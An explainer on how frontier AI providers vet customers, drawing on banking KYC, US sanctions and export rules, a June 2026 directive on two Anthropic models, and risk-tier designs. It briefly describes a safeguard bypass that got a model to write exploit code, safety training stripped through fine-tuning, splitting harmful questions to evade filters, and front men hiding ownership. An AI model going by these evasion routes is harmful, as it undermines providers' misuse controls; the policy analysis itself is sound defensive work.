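# Vetting high-risk users, operators and fine-tuning customers of frontier AI models

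## Who is vetted, and what enhanced vetting means

Vetting is how a company that sells access to AI models finds out who wants access and why, both before granting it and for as long as it lasts. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, because some of their abilities, such as finding flaws in software, are as useful to attackers as to the security professionals trying to stop them. A provider, the company that develops a frontier model and sells access to it, can give most customers light checks. Enhanced vetting is the more thorough checking that a provider reserves for customers or capabilities that carry more risk. Its methods come mostly from banking.

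A user gives a model instructions directly, through the provider's own product or someone else's. An operator is an organisation that builds a product or service on the provider's model for its own users. A fine-tuning customer has a model trained further on its own data or feedback, and the resulting version may behave differently from the one the provider tested. All three are principals, meaning parties the model works for or takes instructions from, and a single company can hold all three roles.

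### Routes to a model

How much a provider knows about the person using its model depends heavily on how that person gets access to the model. For example, an analyst at a hospital might read about a newly published flaw in the software that runs the hospital's website, then ask a model to write a small program that triggers the flaw so she can see whether the hospital is exposed.

If she uses the provider's consumer app, the provider has her email address, the conversation, and perhaps a phone number and a payment card, so it knows little about who she is. If she says she works for a hospital, that is weak evidence, because anyone could say it.

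She might instead use the programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model without the app. The account then belongs to the hospital or one of its contractors. The provider knows the account holder, but a whole department may share the account, and requests don't have to identify the person who sent them.

On a cloud marketplace, the hospital rents the model from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The cloud company holds the contract and the billing record. Depending on its terms with the cloud company, the model provider may see neither the hospital's name nor the analyst's text.

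An operator's product puts another company between the provider and the user. Suppose a security firm sells the hospital a scanning tool that runs on the model. The provider's customer is then the security firm. The analyst is one of perhaps thousands of people who use the tool, and her request reaches the model together with the firm's own instructions.

The firm could also fine-tune the model on its archive of past incidents through the provider's service. The provider can inspect the archive and, if it hosts the fine-tuned model, the model's traffic. The archive contains no information about who will use the fine-tuned model.

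Data retention matters for all of these routes. Providers commonly keep prompts and outputs for a time, which lets them look for misuse, but some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep nothing. The provider may know exactly who such a customer is, but it has no record of what the customer did. OpenAI seems to treat this as a separate risk. When it offered a model specialised for security work in April 2026, it warned that some capabilities might come with extra restrictions for such "no-visibility" uses, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

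### Why the customer's identity matters

An intruder might send the analyst's request word for word. Defensive and offensive security tasks "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques", according to an OpenAI blog post quoted in Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025).

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 requests like hers, all in the same words, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers. However strict it is, a filter that reads only the words must either refuse all of them, including the 990 defenders, or answer all of them, including the ten attackers. If the provider also checks the senders, and nine in ten defenders pass but only one in ten attackers does, it answers 891 defenders and one attacker. This is a far better result, but 99 defenders are still refused, and the attacker who passed now has an approved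 account.

Content filters can distinguish some attackers from professionals, because real requests vary in wording and a long conversation gives a filter more evidence than a single line. But an attacker who knows how professionals write can imitate them, and then the text alone is not enough to tell them apart.

In May 2026, OpenAI published an example of how its product handles a request for a working demonstration of a publicly known software vulnerability. Defenders use such demonstrations to check that a repair holds. At the default level of access, the system flags the chat as a possible security risk, or the model declines to write the demonstration and offers safer help. The flag directs the user to OpenAI's trusted access programme, which relaxes a model's safeguards in one field for customers who have passed extra checks.

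In the blog post that Security Boulevard quoted, OpenAI said that it could not rely on any one category of safeguard, such as vetted access alone. On its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, it acknowledges that asking members for identification and professional use cases will not prevent all misuse. A vetted person's account can also be stolen, which could give the thief that person's access. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individual members who use its most permissive security models to turn on protection against phishing.

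### What banks do

Banks faced the same problem long before AI companies did. A $9,000 transfer looks the same whether it pays for a used car or something illegal, so the bank has to know something about the sender and recipient. Banks use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and what they want the service for, both before and during the relationship. Regulators tend to call much the same process "customer due diligence".

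The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989. FATF adopted the present set of recommendations in 2012 and last amended them in June 2026. Countries then write them into their own law. The tenth recommendation covers customers, and its basic steps appear in CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, a copy that the task force's Caribbean sister body publishes:

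1. Identify the customer, and verify the identity from reliable and independent sources.
2. Identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, whoever appears on paper, and take reasonable measures to verify that too.
3. Understand the purpose of the relationship.
4. Keep watching, and compare what the customer does with what the bank knows about it.

A florist might pass the first three steps when opening an account for the shop's takings, then start receiving large transfers from abroad a year later. Only the fourth step would catch that change. If a bank cannot complete the steps, it must refuse or close the account and consider filing a report with the authorities. In some cases, such as remote business, a bank may finish verifying a customer after the relationship has begun, provided it limits the number, type or size of transactions in the meantime.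 An AI provider that gives unverified people a restricted version of a model is doing something similar, although it may never verify them.

In the United States, the legal basis is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, administered by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) made the four steps explicit duties. Banks already had to identify their customers and, in FinCEN's view, already had an implicit duty to understand and monitor them. The 2016 rule added a general duty to identify the owners of corporate customers.

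Enhanced due diligence means deeper checks for customers whose risk the bank judges higher than normal. For a heightened-risk account, FinCEN's *Guidance on Obtaining and Retaining Beneficial Ownership Information* (2010) described how this might involve verifying the owners and understanding where the money comes from, where it goes, and how the customer and the owner relate to each other. CFATF's published examples add approval by senior management, more frequent updates of identity data and closer monitoring.

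The same text lists signs of higher risk, including nominee shareholders, an ownership structure too complicated for the business, payment from unknown third parties, and business that is not conducted face to face. The last sign is of little use to an AI provider, because nearly all its customers sign up online. CFATF's copy predates FATF's February 2025 revision, which put more weight on proportionality and required countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where risk is low. Checking every customer thoroughly is expensive. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, put the cost of financial-crime compliance in 2022 at $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide.

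### From cloud computing to models

The idea reached AI through computing power. In 2023 the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to run KYC checks on customers who rent enough AI chips to train a frontier model. They recommended that the government work with industry to set a threshold of computing power that covers frontier development without affecting other customers, and revise it as the technology changes. The government should also specify which records cloud companies keep and which high-risk customers they report, build the capacity to design, run and enforce the scheme, and persuade other countries to join.

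Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached at the time. They expected almost all customers to fall far below the threshold and a few far above it, so a cloud company could count chip-hours from its billing records, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and never look at a customer's data. They acknowledged that a customer's stated plans for the chips are hard to verify and that shell companies can hide the real owner. They also drew on banking to warn that rules without penalties do little. Compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties stayed low until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

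Cloud checks of this kind were still a proposal two years later, when *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described a version in which cloud companies would refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified users and compare identities with global watchlists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking the customer's purpose. A customer would declare its line of business and intended workloads, the compute provider would compare the declaration with official records, and an attestation would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. That paper also identifies shell companies as the way to evade the check, which it treats as one layer of enforcement that would not stop the most determined adversaries.

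BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, explained that cloud companies could check AI developers, and AI developers could check the users of their finished models. To illustrate checks on users, it contrasted a genuine cybersecurity firm looking for holes in a bank's systems with an unknown entity in North Korea that wants the same help. It noted that these checks would cost money and reduce privacy, since tying a verified name to someone's conversations with a model creates a sensitive record. Egan and Heim's threshold does not work for checking users, because training a frontier model takes an enormous and visible quantity of chips, whereas a harmful answer may take one conversation, and the person asking for it may be the provider's smallest customer.

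Some companies have used volume as a trigger anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, evidently Nvidia's because it names one of Nvidia's tools, that mentions KYC screening "for users with high output needs" and limits on fine-tuning at will. The evaluation gave the framework 0% for proof that its containment measures, including access controls, would be sufficient. Due diligence schemes for AI now exist, although BlueDot Impact wrote earlier that there were none. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February with automated identity verification for individuals, and the company added more tiers in April.

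### Three questions

Vetting is meant to answer three questions: who the applicant is, who stands behind them, and what they will do. A reassuring answer to one doesn't settle the others. An applicant with a genuine passport may want only harmless help with a spreadsheet, yet work for a genuine company that belongs to a restricted party, meaning a person or organisation that a law, a government order or the provider's own terms bar from some or all access. Another may work for a reputable employer but want to use the model to act on a personal grudge.

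The first question has the best evidence. People have identity documents and photographs, and companies have proof of incorporation. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) also include comparison with independent sources and references from other financial institutions. CFATF adds an easily forgotten check of whether a person who claims to act for a company has the authority to do so. This check would matter a good deal for an API account that a hospital opened and a contractor now uses.

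Banks rely on the customer's own word to establish who owns, controls and funds it. FinCEN defines a company's beneficial owners as anyone who holds 25% or more of it, directly or indirectly, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. A bank may accept what the company's representative says about them unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. Since February 2026, it has had to ask only when the company opens its first account, rather than at every new one, and again when such doubts arise or its own risk procedures call for it. A declaration, meaning a customer's own statement about its identity, ownership, ties or purpose, works for honest customers and careless ones. But finding a hidden tie, meaning a link to a restricted party that the customer has not disclosed, requires records from other sources.

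No document can prove what a customer will do, but before granting access a provider can ask about the intended use and check whether it fits the applicant's business. OpenAI may ask organisations that apply to its Daybreak programme about their cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work they want to support and the workspace they expect to use, along with "verification or trust information". Most of this bears on the first and third questions. Ownership would be covered, if at all, by the "verification or trust information".

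After access begins, the evidence for vetting is how the customer uses the model, and a provider can see more of this than a bank can see of its customers' activity. A bank sees amounts and counterparties, while a provider may see the full text of every request if the access route and retention terms allow it. They may not allow it when the hospital's analyst works through the security firm's tool, and in that case the firm, rather than the provider, knows who she is and what she was trying to do.

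## Which parties are restricted, and by whose rules

A US provider must follow the Treasury's financial sanctions and the Commerce Department's export controls. It also sets its own terms about which countries and companies it will serve. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models. Since then, the government has reportedly helped choose who gets new models first.

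### Sanctions and the 50 percent rule

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of sanctioned people and organisations, called Specially Designated Nationals. Americans and American companies must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party, and generally may not do business with that party. An American provider can't sell a listed person even its cheapest subscription, including for harmless uses.

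The 50 percent rule extends the ban to companies that aren't on the list. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities* (2014), a company counts as blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it in total, directly or indirectly. For example, if one blocked person owns 30 percent of a software company and another owns 20 percent, together they reach the threshold, so a provider may not sell to the company. If either sold one percentage point to someone who isn't blocked, the rule would no longer cover the company.

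Under OFAC's rule, whether a company is blocked generally depends on who owns it, not who controls it. A company isn't blocked just because a blocked person with a 10% stake picks its whole board, except under a few sanctions programmes with broader tests. OFAC still advises caution with such companies, because it may list them later, and it forbids dealing with a blocked person through an intermediary. It has since warned about sham transactions, and the law firm Davis Polk quotes it as having "encountered numerous instances" of blocked persons moving property into opaque structures that hide their continuing interest. The software company might still be blocked after the businessman sold one percentage point if the buyer were a cousin holding the shares for him.

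### The Entity List and the Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and other parties to which exporters may not send certain US goods, software or technology without a licence. The list restricts only exports, so it may not stop a listed company from using a model over the internet. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that BIS advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. On that reading, a listed company could buy access to a model without a licence, unless the provider's terms forbid it.

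Until BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company didn't apply to its legally separate subsidiaries unless they were listed too. Under the rule, Entity List restrictions apply automatically to any entity at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities (BIS, 2025). The rule also covers subsidiaries of companies on a separate list of military end users, and of some sanctioned parties. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, it exempts US companies and doesn't apply to control without ownership. While the rule is in force, an exporter can't rely on checking a customer's name against the government's combined screening list, because that list leaves out subsidiaries restricted only because of their owners.

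The Affiliates Rule was in effect for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to another law firm note, Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). As of December 2026, the rule will take effect again in January unless BIS acts.

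BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) points out that the new date matches the end of the extended trade truce with China. An exporter that began tracing its customers' owners for this rule in October 2025 could have stopped in November and may have to start again in January 2027, even if the owners haven't changed.

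### Providers' own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also limit their services to countries on lists that they publish. Because these lists restrict access by location, a company can get around them by using an office in a supported country. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from restricted regions, including China, were still getting access, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries.

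On 4 September 2025, Anthropic announced that it was adding a test of ownership and control to its terms. The terms now exclude any organisation, wherever it operates, whose ownership puts it under control from a place where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. This includes any organisation "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

Anthropic's main reason was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. These companies would find it hard to refuse, regardless of where they operate or what their staff prefer. Anthropic worried that they could use its models to build products that eventually serve foreign militaries. It also worried that they could develop competing AI with the help of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs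 of another.

Anthropic's ownership threshold is slightly higher than OFAC's. A Paris joint venture exactly half owned by a Shanghai company would meet OFAC's threshold but not Anthropic's. However, OFAC's rule applies only if the owner is under sanctions, whereas Anthropic's depends only on where the owner is headquartered. Most Chinese companies are not under US sanctions, so Anthropic's rule excludes many more of their subsidiaries.

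Anthropic could still refuse the joint venture under its wider test of control if the Shanghai half-owner runs the business. That test makes the rule harder to evade by reducing a stake to 50%. But some customers can't tell whether the rule covers them, because the announcement doesn't say how much influence counts as control below the threshold.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the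 flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

On 12 June, after the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied inside the United States as well as abroad, because US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the country as an export (a "deemed export"). It therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

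According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

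The order allowed Anthropic to keep offering both models to Americans in the United States. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", since an email address and a payment card don't show citizenship. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

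The order's legal basis was also open to doubt. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule that lets BIS require licences where an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for the concern. But the military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, and Lutnick had applied it to all foreigners. He had also treated remote access as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier opinions. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it.

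Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it went beyond what the law allows. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex to his letter. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, so members of the public, including Americans, still couldn't use it, even though a Brazilian engineer at an approved power company could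 use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and outputs. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

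During the same weeks, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to a legal analysis in Mondaq (2026). If it collects this data widely, it could apply a future nationality ban without blocking all users.

### Who chooses the first customers

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

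An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government new models before release, with a review of up to 30 days. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. In July, however, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was now dictating which companies and agencies could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC report, also includes a White House official's denial that the administration approves private companies' releases.

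Both accounts could be partly right. A provider can be legally free to refuse a government request but still have good reason to accept it, especially a few weeks after an export-control order took a competitor's models offline.

By September, companies were keen to join a "trusted partner" programme that gives members advanced models before their public release, but they didn't know what the government required of members, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. A company can check whether it is on the Entity List, but not whether it meets the programme's unpublished criteria, and it may not know whether the government rejected it or hadn't considered it.

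Even allied governments may have to wait for access to new models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

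### The November rule on computing power

In November 2026, BIS issued a broader rule aimed at companies in China and other restricted countries that rent advanced AI chips in data centres elsewhere. An exporter now needs a licence to ship such chips if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a restricted company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

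The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, which is far more than anyone needs to chat with a model. But the rule can affect AI companies that rent data centres, because it also counts computing power that a customer uses to train or provide models for a company from a restricted country, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a developer in Malaysia trains a model for a client in Beijing, whoever supplies the data centre's chips could face a licensing problem. The rule also introduces customer checks for data centres.

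This rule seems to have a stronger legal basis than the June directive because it controls the shipment and transfer of physical chips, which BIS has long regulated, and doesn't depend on treating a conversation with a model as an export.

### Five tests for one customer

These rules depend on different facts about the customer: nationality, location, headquarters, ownership and whether its name is on a list. The table applies the rules to five invented customers. "Nationality" means the distinction between Americans and foreigners in the June directive, which is no longer in force. "Location" means a typical provider's country list, and "headquarters" means the test in the November rule. A customer fails "ownership" if it meets either OFAC's or Anthropic's threshold.

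| Customer | Nationality | Location | Headquarters | Ownership | Named on a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese student in Toronto with a personal account | Fails | Passes | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | No |
| American in the Shanghai office of a US company | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | No |
| American at a Singapore firm that a Shanghai company owns 80% of | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | No |
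| French manager at a Paris firm that a sanctioned Russian owns half of | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | No |
| German engineer at a German-owned laboratory on the Entity List | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Yes |

A provider that checked only locations and names would accept both the Singapore firm, which Anthropic's terms exclude, and the Paris firm, to which US sanctions law forbids any sale. Checking passports would also miss the American in Singapore, because his nationality doesn't show who owns his employer.

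Each test also needs different evidence. A passport establishes nationality, and an internet connection suggests location. To establish headquarters or ownership, the provider needs company records or the customer's own declaration. Even the list check can mislead, because the German laboratory might still be allowed to use a model remotely if BIS's older opinions remain valid.

### Is origin a good reason to refuse?

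Anthropic bases its case for refusing customers by origin on what a government can force a company to do. A Singapore firm with a Chinese parent company may have honest managers who want the model only for customer service, but their good intentions offer limited protection if the Chinese state can compel the parent to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services. Intentions are also hard for a provider to check, whereas it can often look up where a parent company has its headquarters.

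This argument works better for companies under a particular government's control than for foreigners in general. Lutnick said he feared military intelligence in a few countries, but the June directive applied equally to Canadians, Germans and Japanese. Legion's Canadian staff lost access to the models, and so did Americans, because Anthropic couldn't separate its users. Axios described allies whose cyber capabilities suffered from the loss. An order limited to organisations controlled by those few governments would have matched the fear he stated more closely, though Anthropic would have needed to know who controlled its customers.

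Restricting customers by origin also does little if they can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify all of them and produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, and the test covered only one report. Still, the result suggests that refusing Chinese customers this kind of help would cost Anthropic sales without denying them much.

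Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. If that's true, a customer whom Anthropic refuses can't get a model equally good at this elsewhere, and the refusal could give defenders some time. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for the few abilities that no other company offers, and it weakens as competitors catch up.

Restrictions can also drive away customers they were not meant to exclude. One question in the analysis on Mondaq is whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American models that a sudden policy change could make unavailable. A Canadian company that built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model for almost three weeks in June, and might reasonably choose a slightly weaker model with more dependable access next time. If the replacement comes from a developer that does little vetting, the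 US provider loses the revenue and any chance to see misuse.

Another weakness of ownership bans is that they fall hardest on honest customers. A Chinese-owned game studio in Singapore will be refused if it declares its parent company, but may get an account if it names a local front man as its owner. How often the lie works depends on how well the provider can check what customers tell it.

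## Sorting customers into risk tiers

Tracing a customer's owners can cost a provider more than the customer pays for the service, so the provider has to decide which customers need enhanced due diligence. It usually does this by sorting customers into risk tiers. Customers in the same tier face the same checks and may receive the same capabilities.

Restricted parties don't belong in any tier, so a provider should apply the bans first and sort whoever is left.

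### What makes a customer riskier

The capability a customer asks for matters most, because it limits the harm the customer could do. Someone who gets help with spreadsheets can't do much damage even with bad intentions, but someone who gets working code for exploiting a software flaw could use it to break into a hospital's computer systems.

Volume and autonomy affect how far harm could spread before a person notices. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) grades autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 0 a system only answers prompts. At level 2 it carries out multi-step plans with a person checking along the way, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. Volume alone is a weaker sign of risk, since a shop might use a model to answer a million harmless emails. But distillation requires many outputs, so a high-volume customer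 deserves some attention even if each request looks ordinary. The company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* combines identity checks for heavy users with caps on requests. The caps would also slow down a customer who had lied to pass the checks.

The route of access matters too, because a provider sees less of customers who come through a cloud marketplace or an operator's product.

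Some customers can change the model or give others access to it. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed GPT-4's safety training through its fine-tuning service. The provider can detect this and cut off the customer, but only if it monitors for such abuse. A reseller may behave well itself but have many customers the provider doesn't know about.

A customer's location and ownership can affect its risk tier even when no ban applies. A company openly 40% owned by investors in an unsupported country would exceed Anthropic's ownership threshold if a front man held another 11% for them.

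Weak evidence leaves the provider unsure about everything else on the application, though it doesn't make the customer dangerous. It also counts against newcomers, because even an honest company founded three months ago has no audited accounts. But an honest applicant can often fix this problem by sending more documents.

### Three ways to combine the factors

The simplest design is a set of fixed rules, such as the computing-power threshold in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* defines high-risk sales using the US government's published list of "red flags", which are signs that the chips may go to the wrong user or serve the wrong purpose. Fixed rules take little work to apply, and customers can usually work out their tier in advance.

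Dishonest customers who know a fixed threshold can stay below it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of American banks, which must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. People who wanted to avoid a report split their deposits into smaller sums, and Congress then had to make the splitting itself a crime. Fixed rules also miss a customer who comes close to several thresholds without crossing any.

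A weighted score can catch that customer. The provider adds up points for each factor and assigns a tier based on the total. Banks have plenty of experience rating customers. The European Banking Authority (EBA) publishes guidelines on the risk factors banks should consider, and in February the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA (2026), consulted on common standards for customer checks.

According to *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025), banks traditionally built a customer's profile when the account opened, from facts such as nationality, occupation and declared source of funds. The customer's risk rating then often stayed the same unless someone updated it by hand, so banks missed changes in behaviour that could have signalled fraud. Newer systems recalculate the rating as transactions come in. Developers have also started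 to audit these systems for bias, for example by comparing how well they perform for different groups of customers.

Even in an up-to-date score, good marks on several minor factors can cancel out a bad mark on the one that matters, because the score adds factors together. Risk is roughly the chance of misuse multiplied by the damage. Suppose one customer has a one-in-ten chance of doing $1,000 of damage, and another has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 million. The first is far more likely to misuse the model, but the second's expected damage is a hundred times larger ($10,000 against $100).

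A third design deals with this by setting a minimum tier based on the most dangerous capability a customer requests. The customer's score can only raise the tier from there. The drawback is that many respectable customers end up in the top tier. A security firm with a spotless record waits for the same checks as everyone else who wants exploits, and its clients' systems may stay vulnerable in the meantime.

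### Four applicants

Suppose a provider has three tiers. In the basic tier, customers give an email address and perhaps a payment card. In the verified tier, the provider confirms who the customer is. The enhanced tier adds checks on ownership and purpose, and closer monitoring. Four applicants want access:

- A student uses the chat app for coursework and has given only an email address.
- A five-month-old Singapore company wants to buy $45,000 of API access a month to a general model. It says that its two founders own it, but has sent no record to support this.
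- A penetration-testing firm, which clients pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, wants the model to write exploits. It has sent ten years of accounts and several client references.
- A university laboratory wants to fine-tune a model on what it calls "infection data". The university has confirmed that the laboratory exists, but not who will use the finished model.

The weights below are invented, and so are the points. More points mean more risk.

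| Factor (maximum points) | Student | Singapore company | Penetration testers | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability requested (30) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Volume and autonomy (15) | 0 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Route of access (10) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ability to change or resell the model (15) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Place and ownership (15) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakness of evidence (15) | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
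| Total (100) | 15 | 50 | 40 | 60 |

The weighted score puts customers with fewer than 25 points in the basic tier, those with 25 to 49 in the verified tier, and those with 50 or more in the enhanced tier. The floor is the lowest tier allowed for a given capability. It is enhanced for a highly dangerous capability (30 points), verified for a moderately dangerous one (15 points), and basic for any other. The fixed rules put a customer in the enhanced tier if it wants exploits or fine-tuning or spends at least $50,000 a month. Other companies go in the verified tier, and everyone else goes in the basic tier.

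| Applicant | Fixed rules | Score | Floor plus score | Single fact that would change the last result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Basic | Basic | Basic | He asks for a working exploit (enhanced) |
| Singapore company | Verified | Enhanced | Enhanced | An official register confirms that the founders own it all (verified) |
| Penetration testers | Enhanced | Verified | Enhanced | They settle for explanations of published flaws, a moderately dangerous capability (verified) |
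| Laboratory | Enhanced | Enhanced | Enhanced | The data turn out to describe a wheat disease that poses no danger to people (verified) |

Only the floor combined with the score sends both the Singapore company and the penetration testers for enhanced checks. The company avoids these checks under the fixed rules because it spends $5,000 a month less than the threshold. The testers' paperwork is so good that they avoid them under the score alone, even though they want one of the most dangerous things the provider sells.

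If the student asked for an exploit, his score would rise only to 45, which would put him in the verified tier. Without the floor, he could then get the exploit just by providing an identity document.

But the Singapore company's tier depends on made-up weights. If the provider had capped volume and autonomy at 10 points instead of 15, the company would have scored 45 and landed in the verified tier. A provider can't tell whether its weights are any good until it compares customers' scores with what they later did.

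The floor also has a gap, because it applies only to customers who ask for something recognisably dangerous. An attacker may be able to split a dangerous question into parts that each look harmless. The Singapore company, for example, has a basic floor, so if it were buying access to distil the model, only its score would draw attention to it.

### Proposals for tiers

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, tries to close part of this gap by attaching the checks to the model's outputs. Experts would sort a field's knowledge into categories, each requiring a particular kind of verification. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model starts to give a restricted answer, the system checks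 whether the user has the right credential. If not, it refuses and identifies the missing credential, or in doubtful cases it may log the exchange for review.

Because the system refuses restricted answers by default, someone who splits a dangerous question into parts will still need a credential for the restricted ones. The identity check would cost under $2 per user and serves mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. The certificate provides more assurance because it shows that some authority has trusted the holder with dangerous material.

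Classification is the weak point. Wybitul's example of a high-risk question is which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but an immunology student might well ask that for an essay. Students don't usually have biosafety certificates, and in some countries researchers can't get one at all. Wybitul suggests manual approval for people in that position.

The system also has to recognise restricted answers reliably. A separate classifier could do this, but it is often less capable than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit that gap. Wybitul instead proposes keeping knowledge of each restricted subject in its own module inside the model, so that an attacker who avoids activating the module also loses access to that knowledge. This idea was entirely theoretical when Wybitul published it, and the wider framework was also untested.

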